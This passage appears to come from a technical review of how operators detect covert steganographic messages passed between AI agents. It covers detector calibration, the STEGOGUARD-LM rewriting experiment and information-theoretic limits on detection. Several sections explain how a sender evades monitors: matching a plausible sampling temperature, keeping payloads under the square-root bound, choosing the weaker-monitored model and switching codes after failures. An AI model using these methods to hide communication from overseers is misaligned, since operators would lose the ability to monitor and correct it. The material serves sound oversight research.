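Covert messages in the calibration set can make a detector miss most new covert messages. Suppose 30 of 3,000 calibration messages are covert, and the detector scores all 30 higher than any honest message, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. But with a permitted false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a new message must score higher than all but two of the 3,000 to raise an alarm. Because the 30 covert messages have the highest scores, only about one in ten new covert messages will do so.

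Contamination is unlikely to matter if covert messages are as rare as ten in a million, because a sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of containing any. It is dangerous if a new model routinely hides messages. If all of its messages contain hidden ones, the operator will set the threshold near the top of the covert scores, and the alarm will go off for only the intended 0.1% of them.

Discarding the highest scores as a precaution causes the opposite error. If the 3,000 messages were all honest and the operator removed the top 30, the false-alarm rate would be about 1% instead of 0.1%. Bashari and colleagues recommend checking the highest-scoring items, perhaps 50, and removing only those confirmed as bad. This works for their example of financial fraud, because a bank can find out whether a payment was fraudulent. But a person reading a message may not be able to tell whether it contains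 a code, and repeating the random draw would miss a code that the model had learned to write.

Contamination can also raise the false-alarm rate if the covert messages in the sample score lower than honest ones and pull the threshold down. Bashari and colleagues consider this less common in practice, but a sender who understood the detector might try to cause it.

### Repeated tests and changing traffic

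A false-alarm rate applies to a single test, but a monitor runs many tests on each conversation. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per message, and the results are independent, it will flag 63% of honest 100-message conversations at least once. Mohsin and Rahman avoided this in their live monitor by setting the threshold so that only 1% of honest discussions would raise any alarm across all their rounds. The same threshold would be too low for a new model whose agents had longer discussions.

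Running a separate detector for each model version also raises the false-alarm rate. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran their 23 detectors of AI-rewritten abstracts together, each at a false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one of them flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting the 23 thresholds jointly reduced false alarms to about the single detector's level. The median detection rate was still 99.3%, but the detectors missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

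Weighted conformal methods give more weight to calibration items that resemble the new data. Bashari and colleagues mention them as a remedy for some kinds of shifting data. If code reviews made up 10% of the calibration messages and now make up 50% of the traffic, each one counts five times. This can correct for a new mix of tasks if honest code reviews still score as they did before, but a new model changes those scores. In principle, the operator could weight each old message by how much more likely the new model is to write it. For long messages, however, these ratios vary so much that a few messages would determine the threshold, so it is simpler to collect new text.

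Between recalibrations, operators can check the threshold by counting alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million honest messages a day should produce about 1,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 32 if the messages are independent. If the count rises to 1,300 or falls to 58, the detector's scores have almost certainly shifted, because covert messages are too rare to change the count that much. A steady count doesn't prove that the detector still catches covert messages.

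### When an alarm triggers a rewrite

*STEGOGUARD-LM*, from November 2026, shows that a threshold can undermine an otherwise effective defence. In this experiment, when an alarm is raised, a language model rewords the message before delivery to destroy any hidden code.

Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, wrote 160 answers on ten topics. The researchers then tried to produce three covert versions of each answer. The first hid a bit in each token's rank among the model's eight most likely choices. The second hid one to four bits in the choice between synonyms such as "start" and "begin". The third used invisible characters, which a simple rule always found and removed. The main results cover the 104 answers for which all three methods worked.

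The detector combined 17 measurements. Ten described how predictable the text was to two other small models, five compared those two models' results, and two concerned meaning, such as whether the text answered the prompt. For the main results, the researchers tested the detector on topics left out of its training data. They used one threshold meant to flag 1% of clean texts and a more sensitive one that gave the best F1 score, a measure that balances missed messages against false alarms.

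| Texts rewritten | Rank codes blocked | Synonym codes blocked | Clean texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Flagged at the sensitive threshold | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Flagged at the 1% threshold | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Rewriting every text destroyed nearly all the synonym codes, but rewriting only the texts flagged at the stricter 1% threshold destroyed just one. The detector could partly separate synonym codes from clean text, with an AUROC of 0.73, but at the 1% threshold it flagged one text of each kind, which is no better than chance. The overall AUROC of 0.90 does not reflect this weakness because it also covers rank codes and invisible characters, which were much easier to detect.

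The sensitive threshold would be hard to use on real traffic. The researchers chose it on data in which three quarters of the texts carried hidden messages. Most alarms on such data are real, which favours a low threshold. With a million honest messages a day, a system using this threshold would rewrite about 340,000. That might be acceptable for small talk, but a rewrite can damage figures or code.

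The researchers also simulated a sender who learned whether each message got through and switched between rank and synonym codes after a failure. On 48 of the answers, this sender delivered 19 bits in the last round, compared with 10 for a sender who never changed method. All of the successful messages used synonyms, the code the detector was worst at finding. The gain came from only six answers and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Random variation in the rewriting gave no clear advantage. Unlike the main test, this simulation used detectors that had mostly trained on the same answers.

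The stricter threshold gave one false alarm in 104 clean texts. The true rate could be as high as about 4.5%, so the experiment can't confirm that the threshold gives 1%. The threshold appears to have held on new topics, but the experiment didn't test it on a new model, because the detector's training data included text from both Qwen and Mistral.

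## What no detector can do when the source is uncertain

Resetting a threshold or retraining a detector helps only if covert messages still differ measurably from honest ones. A skilled sender can give covert text exactly the same statistics as honest text, and then even a warden who knows the source perfectly can only guess. A less skilled sender can be just as hard to detect if the warden can't rule out an honest source that writes the same way. Mathematicians have proved limits on detection in both situations, but these limits apply only to tests of the text itself, not to tests of behaviour such as the steganographic gap.

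### Hiding a message without a statistical trace

The cryptographer Christian Cachin measured a scheme's security by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between covers and stego texts:

D = Σ_x C(x) log₂ [ C(x) / S(x) ]

Here C(x) is the probability that the honest source writes text x, and S(x) is the probability that the sender does. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A detector boils each text down to a yes or a no, and no such processing can increase the divergence. It follows, as Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains, that the divergence limits every possible detector. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, then

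α log₂ [ α / (1 − β) ] + (1 − α) log₂ [ (1 − α) / β ] ≤ D

For a detector that never raises a false alarm, this simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−D). If D is 0.1 bits, the detector misses at least 93% of stego texts. Pooling independent messages weakens this limit because their divergences add up. A hundred such messages have a total divergence of 10 bits, which lowers the bound on the miss rate to about 0.1%. But if D is zero for one message, it is also zero for a hundred, and the detector flags stego texts exactly as often as covers.

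Some perfect schemes work even when the sender doesn't know the source's probabilities. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives one for sources in which each item depends on a limited number of earlier items, and the sender needs to know only that number. The payload per item approaches the source's entropy, its average unpredictability in bits, which is the most that any perfect scheme can carry. For Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support agent, the entropy is 0.69 bits per choice at a temperature of 0.5, 1.39 at 1 and 1.79 at 2. Lowering the temperature therefore leaves less room for messages hidden in the random draws.

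Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, relaxed the requirement. Covers and stego texts may differ, as long as nobody can tell them apart with a feasible amount of computing. They define a warden's advantage as

| P(warden flags a stego text) − P(warden flags a cover) |

and call a scheme secure if this is negligible for every warden with limited time and limited text. The warden in their proof is a strong one. Besides knowing the hiding method, he can draw samples from the honest source after any conversation history, and he even picks the messages that the sender has to hide.

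Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes still exist for any source with enough variety, provided that the sender can draw samples from the source and that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also shows that secure steganography is impossible if either condition fails.

Language models suit distribution-preserving schemes well because they supply both samples and exact probabilities, and such schemes already exist for them. Yan and colleagues mostly describe problems for the receiver, which may split the text into different tokens from the sender's, or compute slightly different probabilities on other hardware, and then decode the wrong bits. These errors make a scheme less reliable but no easier to detect, although some of the remedies change the word probabilities and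 so leave a trace.

Source mismatch does not affect this limit, because even a matched detector does no better than chance, but it matters a great deal for imperfect schemes.

### An honest source that resembles the covert text

Suppose an operator considers several honest sources plausible, for example because the agents may have run at any of several temperatures. The operator wants a detector whose false-alarm rate is at most α whichever source is the true one. If at least one of these sources is within total variation distance δ of the stego text's distribution, such a detector catches at most α + δ of the stego texts.

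The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. Let A be the set of texts that the detector flags, H the honest source in question, and S the distribution of stego texts.

1. The false-alarm limit means that H(A) ≤ α.
2. The distance means that S(A) − H(A) ≤ δ.
3. Adding the two gives S(A) ≤ α + δ.

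When the warden knows the source, the best detector's two error rates add up to 1 minus the distance, according to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021). So with a distance of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 2.1% of the stego texts, however large its network or training set. A warden who is uncertain about the source has to apply the same rule to whichever plausible source is closest to the stego text.

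The bound also holds if each "text" is a batch of many messages, but δ must then be the distance between whole batches. If the messages are independent, any fixed difference per message adds up, so the distance between batches approaches 1 as the batches grow. Pooling messages therefore detects a sender who is only close to a plausible honest source, but never one who matches such a source exactly.

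The statistician Peter Huber studied the general problem in 1965. He assumed that each of two hypotheses was only approximately right, replaced each with the set of all distributions within some distance of it, and worked out which test had the lowest worst-case error. It was an ordinary likelihood-ratio test with a cap on how much any single observation can count. If a token is 1,000 times as likely in stego text as in honest text, a robust test might treat it as only five times as likely, because a slightly different honest source could produce that token fairly often. The cap makes the test somewhat less sensitive when the operator's model of the source is right. It also can't help if the two sets overlap, since some distribution then counts as both honest and covert.

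### A hidden message or a higher temperature

A small change in temperature can create such an overlap. Suppose a model chooses between two wordings with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.1 changes the odds from 7/3 to (7/3)^(1/1.1), or about 2.16, so the probabilities become 68.4% and 31.6%.

A sender can produce the same change at a temperature of 1 by hiding an encrypted payload, whose bits look like fair coin flips. If those bits decide about one choice in 12, at positions set by the secret key, the first wording's share falls from 70% to 68.4%.

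An operator who knows that the temperature was 1 will eventually notice the shift of 1.64 percentage points in the share of the first wording. After n choices, that share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), so the shift reaches three standard deviations when n is about 7,000. Honest text would then contain the first wording about 4,900 times, with a standard deviation of 38, and covert text would contain it about 4,785 times. By then the sender has transmitted roughly 575 bits.

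If the temperature might have been 1.1, the operator can never detect this sender by counting these choices. The covert text exactly matches a plausible honest source, so δ is zero and the detector's detection rate is no higher than its false-alarm rate, however many choices it counts. Detection becomes possible if the operator knows that the temperature was between 1 and 1.05. The closest honest source then has a share of 69.1%, and about 31,000 choices are enough to distinguish the covert text from it.

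Other choices in the same text may also settle the matter, because a temperature change affects all of them according to one rule and coin flips follow a different one:

| Choice at temperature 1 | Honest text at 1.1 | Coin flips in one choice in 12, at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 70 / 30 | 68.4 / 31.6 | 68.4 / 31.6 |
| 90 / 10 | 88.1 / 11.9 | 86.7 / 13.3 |
| 99 / 1 | 98.5 / 1.5 | 95.0 / 5.0 |

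The most lopsided choices give the strongest evidence. Separating the last two columns by three standard deviations takes about 5,300 choices with a 90/10 split, but only about 110 with a 99/1 split. An operator needs the source model's own probabilities to sort choices this way. A classifier that sees only overall word frequencies would mix choices with different splits together.

A careful sender could leave lopsided choices, such as those at 90/10, alone and use only those near 70/30. But a temperature of 1.1 would have shifted the 90/10 choices too, and a detector would need about 2,500 of them to see that they hadn't moved. To escape this test as well, the sender has to reproduce the whole distribution of text at 1.1, which amounts to running a distribution-preserving scheme for that temperature. Only evidence from outside the text can then help, such as a trustworthy log showing that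 the temperature was set to 1, because text that fits 1.1 perfectly would contradict the log.

### How the safe payload grows with traffic

As Anderson noted, a sender with an imperfect scheme has to hide less per message as the traffic grows. In the 70/30 example, replacing m of n choices with coin flips lowers the count of the first wording by 0.2m on average, and the standard deviation of that count is 0.46√n. To keep the bias at three standard deviations, m can grow only in proportion to √n. If the operator can't rule out a temperature of 1.1, the sender can keep using one choice in 12 indefinitely.

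| Choices made | Safe payload if the operator knows the temperature | Safe payload if it might be 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 575 bits | 575 bits |
| 70,000 | 1,800 bits | 5,700 bits |
| 700,000 | 5,700 bits | 57,000 bits |

The middle column illustrates the square-root law, which Ker first proved in 2006. In its simplest form, each cover consists of n independent bits, and hiding a payload of size m changes the probabilities of the bits it uses. If m grows faster than √n, a detector that just counts the ones becomes arbitrarily accurate. If m grows more slowly than √n, the performance of every detector approaches random guessing. The second result follows from Cachin's bound. The payload changes each bit's distribution by an amount proportional to m/n, so the divergence per bit is proportional to (m/n)². The total divergence over n bits is therefore proportional to m²/n, which shrinks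 to zero.

The law depends on several assumptions. The scheme must be imperfect, since a perfect one can carry a payload proportional to n. *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, by Wang and Moulin, calculates how large that payload can be. The sender's changes must be independent of each other. The secret key must be at least proportional in length to the payload, or a warden can in principle search through the possible keys. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, extends the law to sources in which each item depends on the one before. All these versions also assume that the warden knows the cover source, although the same paper notes that in practice neither side knows it perfectly.

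Ker dropped that last assumption in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) and proved a parallel law for a detector with imperfect information about the covers. A simple calculation suggests why the warden's information matters so much. Suppose the operator doesn't know the 70% figure and estimates it from N choices in honest text. The estimate has its own error, so the largest payload that stays within three standard deviations is now

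m = 6.87 n √(1/n + 1/N)

If the honest sample N grows along with the traffic n, the safe payload still grows with the square root of n. With 700,000 choices in each, the safe payload is about 8,100 bits, compared with 5,700 when the operator knows the exact figure. If the operator stops at 7,000 honest choices and the traffic reaches 700,000, the safe payload rises to about 58,000 bits. The operator therefore has to keep collecting honest choices as the traffic grows, and has to start again from zero after a model update.

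#### Results from radio

Radio engineers have studied wardens who are uncertain about the source more thoroughly, because background noise is hard to measure exactly. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) considered a warden who overhears a sender through noise that flips some of the bits. A transmission adds a few more flipped bits, and the warden has to decide whether there are too many to come from noise alone.

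If everyone knows the noise level, the number of hidden bits can grow only as √n, where n is the number of bits sent. If the warden knows only that the noise level lies in an interval, with every value equally likely, the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to n. For example, the intended receiver might get 1% of the bits wrong, and the warden's false-alarm and miss rates might be required to add up to at least 90%. Over a million bits, the paper's formulas then allow about 560 hidden bits if the warden's noise is known to be 25%, and about 95,000 if it could be anything from 20% to 30%. In the second case, the sender adds at most one percentage point of noise, while the warden's uncertainty about the noise level spans ten.

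Errors are measured differently in this theorem than in the α + δ limit. Che and colleagues average the warden's errors over all possible noise levels, whereas an operator who promises a maximum false-alarm rate has to meet it at every level. They also assume that the noise level stays fixed for the whole transmission and that the warden can't measure it beforehand. A warden who can listen to earlier periods of silence may learn the level, which would remove the sender's advantage.

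Lee and colleagues reached a similar result in 2015 for a weaker warden, who could only compare the total received power with a threshold. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) removed that restriction by adding a jammer, a third party who transmits at randomly varying power. The warden then can't learn the current noise level from measurements of other periods, so the payload can grow in proportion to n whatever detector the warden uses. The jammer needn't be an accomplice. Agents whose prompts and settings change unpredictably between conversations could have the same effect on a text monitor.

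Uncertainty doesn't make the sender completely safe, however. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) found that a sender can keep transmitting at a steady rate with a low risk of detection, but that this rate falls to zero as the permitted risk falls to zero.

### What unlabelled text cannot settle

Operators can try to reduce their uncertainty by adapting a detector to unlabelled text from the new model. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the standard guarantee for this kind of adaptation in 2010. For any detector h in the class under consideration, with old source X and new source Y,

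error of h on Y ≤ error of h on X + ½ d(X, Y) + λ

The distance d measures how differently the detectors in the class behave on the two sources. Any two detectors disagree on some fraction of texts from X and some fraction of texts from Y, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair in the class. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on X and Y that a single detector in the class could achieve.

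An operator can estimate the first two terms on the right, but λ depends on the labels of the new texts, which the operator doesn't have. It can also be large. Suppose covers score 0 and stego texts score 1 under the old model, but they score 1 and 2 under the new one. If the detectors are simple thresholds and there are equal numbers of covers and stego texts, any threshold that works on one model misjudges half of the texts from the other. That makes λ 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing better than chance.

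In a companion paper the same year, Ben-David and colleagues showed that a tighter proof could not remove this weakness. Without labelled examples from the new source, no adaptation method can be sure of success unless the two sources' unlabelled texts are similar and some single detector does well on both. Both requirements hold even under the common assumption that identical texts should get the same label whichever source they come from.

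After a model update, half of a company's agents might choose "is able" over "can" 35% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time. The new model's normal rate may be 35%, with the second group hiding messages by choosing between the words as if by coin flip. Or all the agents may be honest, and the two groups have different system prompts. The unlabelled texts are the same in both cases, so any adaptation method produces the same detector. If that detector flags the second group, it is exactly right in the first case but wrongly flags half of the company's honest agents in the second. If it doesn't flag them, it misses every hidden message in the first case. The operator can find out which case is true by looking up the prompts, but not by collecting more text of the same kind.

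### When the sender chooses the source

The theorems so far assume that nobody chooses the source. In practice the sender may pick it, as in the rock-paper-scissors comparison by Mallet and colleagues. In 2023, Giboulot, Pevný and Ker analysed a contest over mixed sources as a non-zero-sum game, where one player's loss need not equal the other's gain. False alarms are a reason to expect this, since they waste the operator's time without helping the sender deliver anything.

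A small game shows how the operator should change its thresholds when such a choice is possible. Suppose honest traffic comes equally from two models, A and B. Hidden messages raise the detector's scores by 3 standard deviations on Model A but only 1 on Model B. The operator has the capacity to investigate false alarms on 1% of all honest messages.

| Operator's policy | False-alarm rate, A | False-alarm rate, B | Caught on A | Caught on B |
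|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 1% | 1% | 75% | 9% |
| Rates chosen against a strategic sender | 0.0025% | 2% | 15% | 15% |

If the operator sets the same false-alarm rate for both models, the sender uses Model B and is caught 9% of the time. The operator's best response is to spend nearly all of the false-alarm budget on Model B, so that the sender gains nothing by choosing one model over the other. This lowers the average detection rate from 42% to 15%, so it is better than equal rates only if the sender can choose the model.

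Senders can also exploit gaps in a particular detector. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, studied senders who spread a payload over many images and use their own detector to find the safest ones. In earlier work where the sender and the inspector used the same detector, the safe payload grew roughly as n^0.85 for batches of up to 16,000 images. At that rate, a hundred times as many images carry about 50 times the payload, compared with ten times under the square-root law. This seems to happen because the detector hardly reacts to messages in some images, and a larger batch contains more of them. The result is consistent with the square-root law, which concerns the best possible detector.

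When the sender and the warden used different detectors, the safe payload was generally smaller and grew more slowly. Surprisingly, this held whichever of them had the better detector. An operator therefore has good reason to keep its detector away from the agents it monitors, even if better detectors exist.

### Where AI agents break the assumptions

A company that runs its own agents can fix the model version and settings, leaving only one plausible honest source. Rounding errors still leave some uncertainty, which Fleshman put at about one percentage point per token. If the error always fell on the same side of a 70/30 choice, a sender could use one choice in 20 to carry a message without shifting the probabilities by more than the error. These errors mostly cancel out, so the share of choices a sender could use undetected should be much smaller.

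The company may also have evidence that the theorems leave out. Hopper and colleagues' warden doesn't know the key, but an operator who stores both agents' prompts, histories and weights may have it on file. The key may still be hard to find, especially if two copies of a model learned a convention in training and they never mention it in their conversation. Repeating the random draws from recorded seeds may also expose a perfect scheme run by a program outside the model.

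Source uncertainty can hurt the sender too. A distribution-preserving scheme has the right statistics only if it imitates the source the warden expects. If the operator updates the model and the sender's program still uses the old one, the output will look like the old model's, which an operator who knows the new model can detect. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, found that a sender who knows too little about the source's past states can suffer "catastrophic results". Agents also don't normally see their own token probabilities or control the sampling software, so an agent that hides a message just by trying to sound innocent will probably leave some trace.

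Codes that a model has learned cause the opposite problem. The theorems compare stego text with what the honest source would have written, but a learned code is part of the model's ordinary output, so δ is zero even if the operator knows every setting. A useful comparison would require knowing what the model would have written without the secret or without the code, which no log records.

The growth laws are also less reassuring about agents than about spies with long documents to send. Under these laws, a sender can't keep up a fixed rate forever against a well-informed warden, but an agent may need to send very little. The pairs in Dineen and colleagues' game succeeded with two bits per message. Replacing two of a hundred 70/30 choices with coin flips shifts the expected count of the more likely option by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too little for an operator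 to detect in one message even if the source never changes.
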